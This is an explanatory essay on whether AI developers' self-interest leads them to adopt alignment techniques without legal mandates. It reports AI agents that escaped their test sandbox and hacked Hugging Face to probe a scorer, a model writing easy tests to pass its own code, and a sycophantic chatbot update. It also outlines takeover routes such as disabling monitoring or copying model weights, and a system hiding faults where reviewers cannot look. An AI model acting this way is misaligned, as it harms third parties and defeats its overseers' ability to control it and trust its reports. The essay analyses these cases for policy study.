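# Do AI developers' own losses from misalignment lead them to adopt safety techniques without mandates?

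## The claim that developers will protect themselves

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI systems; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The company trains a very large network on text and other data, then rewards it for outputs that people or other programs rate highly, rather than programming its behaviour line by line. The resulting system may pursue goals or behave in ways that the developer did not intend, which researchers call misalignment.

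Rohin Shah, who leads work on alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, described a mundane case of misalignment in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. An AI system is asked to write a program and the tests that will check it. It cannot write a program that fully works, so it writes tests that are easy to pass and then code that passes them. The customer gets software that looks finished but doesn't fully work. At the other extreme is a system capable enough to take control away from people, with goals that give it a reason to try. Shah described some of what a takeover would require. The system might start a copy of itself with the monitoring switched off, or send its weights (the numbers that hold everything it has learned) to computers that its developer does not control. He thinks such a catastrophe is unlikely, but plausible enough to spend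 his career on.

An alignment technique is a method of training, testing or design meant to make a system do what its developer intends. Shah's team has one for cases like the easy tests. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, a reward for the finished code also reinforces the earlier steps that led to it, including writing weak tests. Shah's team instead has an overseer score the tests separately, on how useful they look for the job ahead, and doesn't use the reward from the later coding step to reinforce the test writing. The system then gets no extra reward for writing weak tests, even if the overseer would never have spotted the trick. Other techniques don't change training. For instance, a developer can run a second program that reads the reasoning a system writes down as it works and alerts staff to anything suspicious.

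A mandate is a legal duty to use a technique or meet a safety standard, with a penalty for failing to. Without one, a developer adopts a technique only if the people in charge choose to. A company's published promises do not change this, because the company can withdraw them. Shah's example was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling the dangers of more capable models. The first version made explicit, firm commitments, and later versions softened many of them. Shah approved of the softening, since research moves on and a fixed promise can turn out to be a bad one. That may well be right, but it also means that a promise cannot replace a legal duty as a guide to what a company will do under pressure.

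### Shah's argument in 2019 and in 2026

Economists expect a company to take too little care when the harm it does falls mainly on outsiders, as when a factory pollutes a river. They call this an externality. Some AI researchers think misalignment is different because it would also harm the developer.

AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019) contains an early statement of this view. It is the transcript of an August 2019 interview with Shah, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, asked why he was more optimistic than many of his colleagues. He estimated the chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people at very roughly 90%, even if the researchers and donors then devoted to protecting the long-run future did nothing more. The estimate covers only the risk from AI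 systems that pursue goals other than humanity's, not other ways AI might lead to disaster. Shah said that 90% felt too confident.

His main reason was that AI would improve gradually. Systems would fail in small ways before they could fail fatally, and researchers would fix the underlying fault instead of patching the symptom and releasing the system again. Developers' self-interest plays a supporting role in this argument, as a reason to expect that they would make these repairs. The summary by AI Impacts covers this in one line: the institutions building AI have reason to take care, since they would lose as much as anyone if humanity died out.

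Shah made the argument later in the interview, when Asya Bergal, an interviewer, asked whether competition would push people to build more powerful AI despite safety failures. He replied that this seemed "somewhat untrue" to him, and argued that the usual comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading. Nuclear strategy depends on the power to hurt the other side, but with a misaligned AI, he said, "if the destruction happens, that affects you too". A country that drops a bomb on an unarmed enemy isn't harmed by the bomb, whereas a developer that releases an AI system bent on human extinction would be among its victims.

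When Bergal asked about rivals, Shah considered the hardest case he could think of, in which the United States and China each believe that whoever first builds human-level AI "wins the universe". That would worry him a bit. But because extinction is worse than losing, he expected both governments to take much less risk than they would if only winning were at stake. He also doubted that the race would have a finish line, since each side's systems would keep improving.

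Shah claimed that fear of extinction reduces recklessness, but not that it reduces it to the right level. He also did not think that fear would be enough without warning. If AI went from below human ability to far above it within a week, he would put the chance of doom at something like 70%, though he endorsed this number even less firmly than his others. A developer with every reason to be careful can still be unprepared for a danger that arrives before anyone has seen a smaller version of it.

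A version of this argument from forum debate is that a company whose shareholders are all dead has a shareholder value of zero. This leads easily to the claim that the leading companies will adopt a solution to the alignment problem as soon as somebody finds one, provided that it does not cost too much. The claim depends heavily on that condition. Putting the argument in terms of money also changes it, because investors can lose at most the value of the company through their shares, while Shah was talking about people's lives.

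By the time of his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shah had spent years working at one of the institutions he had been describing. The episode came out on 2 June 2026, according to Play Podcasts, but its host, Rob Wiblin, says it was recorded on 4 December 2025, so Shah's remarks predate anything that happened in 2026. Shah argued that none of the arguments for catastrophe shows it to be the likely outcome, and that developers will see many of the problems in advance and do something about them. He did not repeat the point about extinction. He conceded that a system that knows it is too weak to take over might behave well until it is strong enough, so a technique that works on today's systems has to keep working once systems are strong enough to take over.

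Shah took a favourable view of the companies' motives. DeepMind has funded a team working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most intellectual work) since before he joined, though it did not have to. But Gemini, Google's main AI model, must meet something like a hundred requirements at once, including speed, support for many languages and following instructions, and a change that improves safety can unexpectedly damage one of the others. The company can therefore make only a few safety changes at a time. "They do care", Shah said, but he advised outsiders to think of AI companies as apathetic and to bring them proposals that spell out exactly what to do and why it will hurt nothing else.

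He was speaking for himself, though about his own employer, so his remarks call for some caution. Still, they suggest he doesn't think the incentive is enough on its own. He recommended outside auditors with real access to the companies, said that somebody needs to be "holding us accountable", and named governments as a natural choice. His own team can only advise, so Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, can release a model against its recommendation.

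Between 2019 and 2026 the emphasis moved from what developers want to do to what they manage to do. An earlier 80,000 Hours episode, *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, already argued that it is not enough for humanity to know how to align AI systems, because each company's management must also pick the right methods and have the practical skill to apply them.

### The argument in premises

Neither interview sets the reasoning out formally. Put in order, it needs four premises:

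1. The losses from misalignment fall on the developer.
2. Those losses are large compared with the cost of the technique.
3. The developer reduces them by adopting the technique itself.
4. The developer's leaders see the losses and give them due weight.

Therefore the developer adopts the technique, and nobody has to force it.

Shah's remark about extinction strongly supports the first premise in the case of extinction itself, because everyone at the company would die too. It provides much less support when an AI system cheats on a customer's tests, or damages a stranger's business without hurting its developer. Those cases need separate evidence.

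The second premise compares two amounts, and the severity of extinction is only part of that comparison. A developer also has to consider how likely extinction is and how much a given technique would reduce that likelihood. If the reduction is very slight, it may not justify a long delay from the company's point of view.

Rivals matter for premise 3. If one company's system can kill everyone, a second company's careful work on its own systems protects it only from those systems. Shah's contrast with nuclear weapons shows that the careless developer suffers too, but it leaves open whether the careful one is any safer.

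Shah offered two anecdotes as evidence on the fourth premise, which is about people. Google DeepMind used to survey its researchers on their views of AI risk and ask what had changed their minds about safety. With perhaps one exception, they named a jump in AI capabilities, such as the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. The second anecdote concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. For a year or two, outsiders complained that models were hopelessly vulnerable to them. According to Shah, the company had not tried to prevent jailbreaks because it did not think its models were capable enough for misuse to do serious harm, and it started trying once it thought they were. Both anecdotes suggest that people become more concerned about safety when they see AI become more capable, which is encouraging if the danger grows visibly. However, they are one manager's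 recollections, and the survey covered researchers, who do not make the final decision to release a model.

Even if all four premises hold, the amount of safety a developer chooses for itself may not be enough for everyone else. Adoption is usually a matter of degree. A company can monitor a tenth of what its systems do or all of it, and can test for a week or for six months. If it considers only its own interest, it will stop testing when another week would cost it more than the losses that week would spare it. People outside the company also stand to lose, so they might want it to test for much longer.

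If the claim is true, companies will adopt good safety techniques much as they adopt faster chips, so most of the work is finding those techniques, and money for AI safety should go mainly to research. If it is false, a technique can work and still go unused. Someone must then also get companies to use it, whether through law, auditors, insurers, or customers who refuse to buy without it, and that takes different skills from inventing it. Shah said in 2019 that case studies of how people had handled earlier technologies, or of how AI researchers deal with problems, could change his mind about whether developers would fix problems by default.

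### The adoption condition

The premises fit into a single comparison. A developer adopts a technique if

(fall in probability) × (own loss) × (weight given to it) + (commercial gain) > (cost, including ground lost to rivals)

or, in symbols,

Δp × L × w + G > C

Here Δp is how much the technique lowers the probability of some harm, and L is what the developer, its owners and its executives would lose if that harm occurred. The weight w is how much the developer's leaders count that loss, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they count it in full. G is whatever the technique earns, for instance because a more reliable product sells better, and C is everything it costs. If a technique affects several harms, one adds up Δp × L × w across them.

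This is ordinary expected-cost reasoning, like a warehouse owner's when deciding whether to buy sprinklers. As an invented example, suppose that a developer's own stake is $300 billion, and that a technique lowers the chance of a disaster that would wipe out that stake from 3 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. That reduction of 0.001 makes the technique worth $300 million to a developer that gives the loss its full weight, so the developer adopts it if it costs $200 million. If its leaders give the loss only half weight, the benefit falls to $150 million, and they adopt the technique only if it also brings in more than $50 million of business. If they treat the disaster as too remote to think about, the weight w is 0, and they adopt only if the commercial gain alone exceeds $200 million.

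Suppose the same disaster would cost the world a hundred times what it would cost the developer. The technique is worth $30 billion to the world but only $300 million to the company. If it costs $1 billion, a company that calculates correctly and means no harm will still turn it down.

We don't have these numbers for real techniques. Shah's list for 80,000 Hours of what a company considers before adopting outside research gives some idea of what C includes: computing power, the delay before a user gets an answer, the difficulty of building the technique, and the number of separate teams that must cooperate on it. A set of training examples that improves safety may also make the model worse at something unrelated, which would stop the company from using it. A single technique can add to both sides of the comparison. Scoring each step separately, as Shah's team does to discourage easy tests,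 rules out some brilliant moves along with the dishonest ones, because an overseer cannot always tell them apart. Shah guessed that at present levels of ability it would still make systems better overall, but would require much more human labour. He said this was speculation that his team's paper had not tested.

The following sections cover L, then G and C, then how rivals affect Δp and C, and then w. The last sections cover the record of other industries and of AI developers.

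## Which losses fall on the developer and which on others

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who had no part in the decision and aren't compensated or charged for it. Pollution is the standard example. Suppose a paper mill's smoke costs its neighbours $5 million a year in medical bills and ruined crops, and a filter that stops the smoke costs $1 million a year. The filter would save the neighbours five times its price, but the mill's owner doesn't buy it because the owner would pay for it and get nothing back.

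A cost must meet both halves of the definition to be an externality. A customer who knowingly buys a cheaper, less reliable product has a part in the decision, so the customer's losses when it breaks aren't an externality. If a court makes the mill pay its neighbours the full $5 million every year, the cost becomes the mill's own and the owner buys the filter. Benefits can also be external. For example, a developer that publishes a good alignment technique helps rivals who paid nothing for the research.

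Some losses fall only on the party that causes them, as when a baker burns a batch of bread. Others fall almost entirely on outsiders, as with the mill. In a shared risk, the same event harms both the party that causes it and other people. For example, an explosion at a fireworks factory destroys the factory and the houses across the road. Shah's remark about extinction implies that misalignment is a shared risk.

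### Why a shared risk is still partly external

A factory's owner has good reason to prevent an explosion that would harm both the business and its neighbours, but that reason covers only the owner's share of the loss. If the explosion would cost the owner $10 million and the neighbours $40 million, an owner who thinks only of the business will spend on prevention as if the whole loss were $10 million. The other $40 million is an externality, even though the risk is shared, unless somebody makes the owner pay it.

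In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), finance researcher David Tan uses the same distinction in a mathematical model of a race between two competitors to build human-level AI. Tan contrasts the usual externality, where a third party bears all the harm, with a catastrophe that harms both competitors equally. If each loses D, the pair loses 2D. A competitor that counts its own loss in full therefore counts only half of the total, and it releases its system sooner than would be best for the two together. The model includes only the two competitors' losses. If they are companies, everyone else's losses would add to the total.

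The objection is partly right, though. If a $50,000 valve would prevent a likely explosion, the owner buys it to save the factory, and the neighbours are protected for free. The external $40 million matters only for precautions that cost more than they save the owner. A developer's own losses might therefore be enough to make it adopt cheap safety techniques but not expensive ones.

If a factory explodes, the neighbours can sue, and an owner who expects that will take more care beforehand. Nobody could sue an AI developer after extinction, so the prospect of a lawsuit over it can't encourage the same care.

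### Seven cases, sorted by who pays

Misalignment covers events that differ considerably in who bears the losses. Several involve agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. The table compares these events with the two factories and a case of crime.

| Case | Loss to the party that causes it | Loss to others | Who bears most of it |
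|---|---|---|---|
| A factory smokes | Next to nothing | Health, crops, clean air | Others |
| A factory explodes | The factory | Homes and lives nearby | Both |
| A criminal uses a model for fraud | To the developer, some reputation and perhaps a lawsuit | The victims' money | Others |
| A model flatters its users | Little at first, and perhaps a gain in business | Users act on bad advice | Others |
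| An agent sabotages its developer's research | Time, money and trust in its own results | Little at first | The developer |
| An agent breaks into another company | Investigation, delay, reputation | Data, repairs, staff time | Both |
| People lose control of a powerful AI system | At the extreme, everything | At the extreme, everything | Both |

The fraud case isn't usually classed as misalignment. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with contributions from over 100 experts, separates malicious use from malfunctions and counts loss of control as a malfunction. The table includes fraud because it is the closest AI counterpart to the smoking factory.

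Flattery is a form of misalignment whose harm falls largely on others, much like a factory's smoke. Many people enjoy hearing that they are right, so a developer may earn money from flattery for as long as customers don't recognise it as a fault. When a model sabotages its developer's own research, the developer bears nearly all of the loss, at least until outsiders start relying on the results, which could happen quickly if the research is about safety. Unlike pollution, then, sabotage mainly harms the party responsible for it. The same is partly true of break-ins and loss of control, but not of flattery.

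### The attack on Hugging Face

Break-ins have the best evidence, because one happened in July 2026. Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym, 198 of which its models had never solved. OpenAI ran the test without some of the safeguards it applies for customers, to measure the models' full ability.

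Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents stuck on their tasks found a way to leave messages for one another and then to get onto the internet. They looked for help in other organisations' systems, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a researcher from another group, Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They could already produce the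 answers by cheating, but their messages show that they believed the scorer would reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI's version did not include that check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

METR took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. The counts are estimates, and for much of the reading the investigators had to rely on AI agents that were often unreliable.

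This was misalignment, because OpenAI had asked its models to hack a practice target and they hacked a real company. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised but carried on, while a few refused to take part. In September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributed the break-in to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks" and called it the most severe case of its kind the company had found.

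### What it cost, and whom

The best-documented cost to OpenAI is computing. Its staff told a security conference in August that the investigation had used 3 million GPU hours (GPUs are the chips that run AI models). Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, consulted three infrastructure experts, who valued that computing time at $4 million to $15 million, depending on the chips. She cautioned that OpenAI may not have spent anything extra, since it could have taken the time from its existing research budget.

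The agents also broke into OpenAI's own research systems. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI described rebuilding a group of research machines along with their database and storage. It stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible and of the models derived from it. In a shorter account the same day, it reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research", including a pause in some training. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

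It is hard to say how much of that delay the attack caused. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that new safeguards would add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. But OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically. It was also preparing for Astra, a model it had not yet released and considered a critical cybersecurity risk.

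The attack did not affect customer data or interrupt products, according to OpenAI, so the company's direct losses were in research rather than sales. It could also lose money through damage to its reputation. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Forlini, a journalist, predicted that its handling of the attack would affect the opening price. Such a loss could easily exceed the cost of the investigation, but it might not occur at all.

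Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes rebuilding machines, replacing passwords and keys, hiring outside investigators and staff working around the clock, but gives no total cost. Hugging Face published it on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private collections of code. They also opened five customer datasets, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper article that draws on NBC News.

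The attack did not ruin Hugging Face. In September the chip maker Nvidia announced a deal to buy it for $12.93 billion (Exame, *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA*, 2026). We can't tell whether the price would have been higher without the attack.

Other people had smaller losses. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens (the codes that let programs into an account) and to check for strange activity. Nvidia's chief executive said the site had more than 18 million developers, researchers and creators. If one in a hundred of them spent ten minutes on this, it took 30,000 hours in total. In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. METR contributed its investigators' time, and OpenAI supplied the computing credits, worth roughly $400,000.

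Some outsiders, the other customers of the software company JFrog, presumably ended up safer. The agents had found previously unknown flaws in a widely sold JFrog program that OpenAI used to manage software packages. OpenAI reported the flaws to JFrog and helped it test the repairs.

How much of Hugging Face's loss falls on OpenAI depends on how much OpenAI compensates it. OpenAI helped with the forensic work and gave Hugging Face access to its models for defence. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked for $100 million worth of computing power to develop better cyber defences and said he did not want to sue. One reason, according to *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), a Russian-language report of his CNN interview, is that a company of about 200 people has neither the resources nor the wish for long litigation against the largest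 AI developers. He described the talks with OpenAI as good, but TechSpot noted that OpenAI had not publicly agreed to the request. If it never does, Hugging Face will have absorbed most of its own losses, even though the attack was very public and OpenAI is very rich.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI on 29 September. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that the group wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without permission. The group is not seeking damages, and Hugging Face is not a party to the case. The complaint cites a California law that bars a company from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

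California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later filed his own suit against OpenAI. He argued that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI had knowingly run dangerous models in a flawed test environment, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*, a Turkish news report. Suits like these can add to a developer's own losses through legal fees and court orders, even if the victim receives nothing.

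### Harms that are spread out, late or hard to trace

A market failure occurs when people acting in their own interest leave undone something that would be worth more to everyone than it costs. Externalities, such as the harm a company does to outsiders, are a common cause. Outsiders can make the company bear the loss by suing or taking their business elsewhere, but only if they know they were harmed, know who is responsible and have lost enough to bother. A company therefore has less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

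Hugging Face suffered most of the damage from the attack on it and noticed within days. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and connected the agents to the attack. Hugging Face had meanwhile found the name of an OpenAI machine in its own inquiry, so it might well have traced the attack without help. By contrast, the ten minutes that each user spent are too small a loss for anyone to sue over.

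Other incidents may be harder to see from outside. SGGP reported that California's complaint alleges OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, 27 of which it had made public. The court has not yet tested that claim, and many of the cases may have harmed nobody. But anyone harmed by an undisclosed case would have had trouble finding out who was to blame.

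Flattery can have all three features. A user who takes a bad job because a model praised the plan may not regret it for a year, and will struggle to show that the model was at fault. Across millions of users, such losses could be large in total even if no single loss is large enough to justify a lawsuit.

A developer's own losses can also come late or be hard to trace. OpenAI's agents knocked out one of its internal services on 4 July, a week before they attacked Hugging Face. Staff repaired it, and the security tests resumed on 7 July. A team had seen an agent using the message board in late May, but the leaders handling the outage did not realize the board existed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described OpenAI as having missed, and failed to act on, several warning signs. The early loss fell on OpenAI, as the first premise requires, but OpenAI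 treated it as an ordinary security fault.

Deliberate sabotage would be even harder to recognise, because a research team with subtly wrong results may conclude that its idea was bad. Bengio and colleagues write that evidence on AI's risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. They also report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a developer could miss a dangerous ability before release. In the extreme case, loss of control, the developer would share fully in the loss. But as Shah conceded, a system could behave well until it was strong enough to take over, in which case its developer might suffer no losses beforehand.

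## Faults that customers notice and faults they do not

Part of a developer's own stake is commercial, since faults in an AI system can drive customers away long before anyone loses control of the system. Customers who notice that the system has done something wrong complain or move to a rival. When the developer hears the complaints or sees its income fall, its staff look for the cause, change the system and watch whether the complaints stop. If they do, the product sells better, and the extra income is part of the commercial gain, G, in the adoption condition.

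This sequence can fail at any step. Customers don't complain about faults they don't notice, and a developer that hears complaints may misread them or make an easy change that ends the complaints without fixing their cause.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and four days later it began withdrawing the update. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to produce responses that pleased users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, as well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

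The fault came partly from OpenAI's attempt to use customer feedback. In reinforcement learning, the company scores a model's answers on several measures, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users, and the weight it gives each score shapes the finished model. For this update it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new score, together with other changes, weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked like an improvement when staff examined it separately.

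OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The update did well on automatic tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, while some of the company's expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

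By Sunday 27 April, after two days of watching how people used the update, OpenAI staff could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday they started restoring the previous version. On 29 April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that free users had the old version back and that paying users would follow, in a post reproduced in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. By then the press had taken an interest. Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, called the fault "a big story" and said several journalists had already contacted him about it.

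OpenAI did not mention lost sales or cancelled subscriptions in either statement. Complaints, embarrassment and the company's own monitoring seem to have been enough to prompt the withdrawal, which no law required. This is good evidence that a developer will correct a fault that many customers can see.

Customers' approval helped cause the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw the model, so the withdrawal is weaker evidence that customers steer a developer towards alignment. Users pressed the thumbs-up button on agreeable answers, and those in the trial liked the result. OpenAI concluded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give more weight to whether people stay satisfied over time. A model that flattered less might have passed the same trial and stayed in use, since fewer people would have noticed the flattery.

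### Why industry pays for alignment

The more general case for trusting the market is that an AI system nobody can direct is hard to sell. Shah made this argument to 80,000 Hours in June 2023. He said developers already had models capable enough for many useful products, but it was unclear whether they could get those models to do what they wanted. He said alignment work, or more broadly getting a model to do good things and not bad ones, had become "the bottleneck to actually getting useful products out into the world", and he had noticed interest in it growing across DeepMind as a result. If he was right, safety teams and sales teams often want the same thing.

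In the Future of Life Institute's 2020 interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, AI researcher Andrew Critch predicted that the problem of making an AI system do what a person wants would not be neglected, "because it's so profitable". He argued that recommending films a viewer will enjoy is already a small alignment problem, and that a company that solves it makes money. He also saw no chance that Uber, Google or Amazon would forget about robustness, which is a system's ability to keep working when conditions change, such as when a self-driving car trained on dry roads encounters rain.

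Critch expected problems to be neglected when they are both hard and unprofitable to solve. His main example was cooperation among AI systems that belong to different people and companies. Uber's and Waymo's cars have to share the road, and a country can make both companies follow the same rules, but no single authority can do that for systems in different countries. He considered the resulting harm an externality, like air pollution from cars. He thought the most likely cause of human extinction was this kind of externality, produced by the combined effects of systems that each do roughly what their owners want.

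In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, a post from the same year, Critch put numbers on this view. He scored ten research areas on how neglected they were in 2015 and 2020 and how neglected he expected them to be in 2030, with 10 meaning extreme neglect. He called the scores entirely subjective. The table gives the scores for six of the areas.

| Research area | Purpose | 2015 | 2020 | 2030 (forecast) |
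|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | Find out what a person wants | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness | Keep a system working in new conditions | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Interpretability | Understand how a system reaches its outputs | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Train systems that interact with one another | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Computational social choice | Combine many people's preferences | 7 | 5 | 4 |
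| Accountability | Make systems and their owners answerable | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch expected the neglect of multi-agent reinforcement learning to end because companies will want fleets of machines that work together. His forecast therefore depends more on profit than on the number of systems involved. Interpretability tools might reveal faults that a system's behaviour doesn't. In 2020 Critch saw no technology company beating its competitors by understanding its models better, but he thought that would change once poor understanding began to delay the next product.

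### When the customer is another company

Many people use an AI model through another company's product. Suppose a travel agency pays a developer for the model behind its website's chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the traveller will probably blame the agency. The developer learns of the fault only through how much the agency is willing to pay for a better model.

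Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses this example to introduce a mathematical model of one supplier and several competing firms. The paper is about harms such as toxicity, misuse and misinformation, and it explicitly leaves out catastrophes. The supplier first decides how much safety training to give its model. It then bargains with each firm over a fee. Each firm may add safety training of its own, and finally the firms compete for customers. A firm's cost for each unit it produces is

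c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the amount of safety data the supplier trains on, and k is the amount the firm adds. The constant a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, and b sets how much accidents cost the firm. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the supplier's general data carries over to the firm's task, and β measures how fast accidents become rarer as the data grows. More data always lowers the cost, but each addition lowers it by less than the one before.

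In the main version of the model, accidents cost the supplier nothing directly. It invests in safety because a safer model is worth more to the firms, so it can charge them more, but bargaining gives it only part of that extra value. Suppose it gets half, firms pay a fixed subscription, ρ is one half, and the firms do some training of their own. Tsoy's formulas then imply that the supplier collects a quarter of the safety data that would maximize the combined profit of the supplier and the firms. The firms would gain if they jointly paid it to collect more, but each of them bargains alone.

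By contrast, competition generally leads the firms to spend more on safety than would bring the industry the most profit. A firm with a safer chatbot has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, and it doesn't count their losses. In the numerical example, the firms' own training makes up for what the supplier leaves out, so the chatbots are just as safe but cost more to make. If it would be cheapest for the supplier to do all the training, the chatbots can also end up less safe when the supplier holds back.

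This incentive is weaker than Shah's remark about a bottleneck suggests, because customers bear some of the loss from a faulty model, and only part of their loss reaches the developer through the price. Tsoy finds that a legal minimum for safety would never reduce total investment, though a very strict one might drive the supplier out of the market.

These results are theoretical, and Tsoy does not test them against data from real companies. The model also assumes that extra safety data never makes a system less useful. Most importantly for catastrophic misalignment, the model includes only accidents that cause a firm losses. If nobody notices a fault, it adds nothing to b, and neither the supplier nor the firms have a reason to spend money on it.

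### Why sales do not reveal hidden misalignment

Misalignment is hidden if it does not show in ordinary use or in the developer's tests. Buyers can compare only what they see, so a misaligned system will sell as well as an aligned one that looks equally good.

A fault can stay hidden because it is rare. Suppose a system does something disastrous once in a million tasks. A customer who gives it 1,000 tasks has a 99.9% chance of never seeing the disaster. If all customers together give it a billion tasks, about a thousand disasters will happen. Critch calculated that one needs to be about 99.99994% sure of each action to be even 55% sure that a million actions will all avoid some terrible outcome. If a system failed a hundred times as often as that, most customers with 1,000 tasks would still never see a failure.

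A fault can also stay hidden because it produces work that people like. Critch's later post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), gives an example. Companies buy software that helps managers, then let it replace the managers, and firms that hold back fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with one another and sell people excellent goods at very low prices. Their boards eventually cannot tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". Nobody can make a legal case against the companies, because consumers are doing so well. By the time people understand that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down.

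The story fits badly with Critch's confidence that industry will solve alignment. If each company's software really did what its owners wanted, it is hard to see why it would ruin them. One reply in the forum debate over the story was that companies do have a commercial incentive to work on alignment, but that it ends too early. For many purposes, people will be reasonably happy with a misaligned system that seems to do a good job, keeps the board content and passes the best audits humans can do. Companies would keep paying for alignment only until their customers were satisfied, and those customers might still be far from safe.

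Companies spend heavily on auditors and controls because they have seen other companies lose money to hidden fraud. The usual argument is that developers will guard against misalignment for the same reason, since a misaligned system, like a dishonest employee or careless accounting, can look fine for years. This is a fair point about any fault that will eventually hurt the company, but hidden misalignment might produce no visible losses to learn from until the systems involved were very capable.

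### Whether repairs remove the hidden faults too

Much of the disagreement is about what happens when a developer fixes the faults that customers can see. In his 2019 interview, Shah expected researchers to repair the underlying fault. On this view, early failures are valuable because engineers learn from them. After a bridge falls, they improve more in the next bridge than the bolt that broke. The opposing view is that a developer can train a system to stop showing a fault without removing it, and that this will usually be quicker than repairing the fault.

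Suppose a company uses an AI system to write financial reports, and the system makes up figures in 10% of them. Reviewers catch the problem in half of those reports, so they complain about 5% of all reports. The developer retrains the system, penalising it for made-up figures that a reviewer would have caught. The system might then stop making up figures altogether, or it might stop only where reviewers would catch it and continue in the other 5% of reports. Either way, complaints fall to zero and the developer sells the same number of subscriptions.

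Training may not distinguish a system that is always honest from one that is dishonest only where nobody can tell, because it rewards what reviewers see and both would earn the same reward. Shah told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that he found a related argument strong. It holds that even if a developer rewards exactly the right things, the trained network may not pursue them, because it only needs to have learned something that earned the reward during training.

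To find out which system it has, the developer would need a check that it had not used in training, such as paying accountants to redo a random sample of reports from scratch. That costs money, and no customer is asking for it. In the adoption condition, the shallow repair and the deep repair bring the same commercial gain as long as the fault left by the shallow one stays hidden. If the shallow repair costs less, sales alone give the developer no reason to choose the deep one.

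OpenAI used both kinds of repair on the flattering update. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt to instruct the model to behave differently, without changing the model's training. Next, it returned to the older version, which removed the training changes that had caused the problem. OpenAI then added tests for flattery to its release process and revised its rules more widely. Until then, its tests for deception had mostly tracked progress and could not block a release by themselves. It promised to treat deception, invented facts and unreliable behaviour as possible reasons to block a release, even if users in a trial liked the model.

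So one embarrassing fault led a developer to look harder for others, much as the optimists expect. It's less clear how many kinds of fault such a search can find. The flattery was easy to recognise once people looked for it, but a test for deception can catch only deception that its designers know how to recognise.

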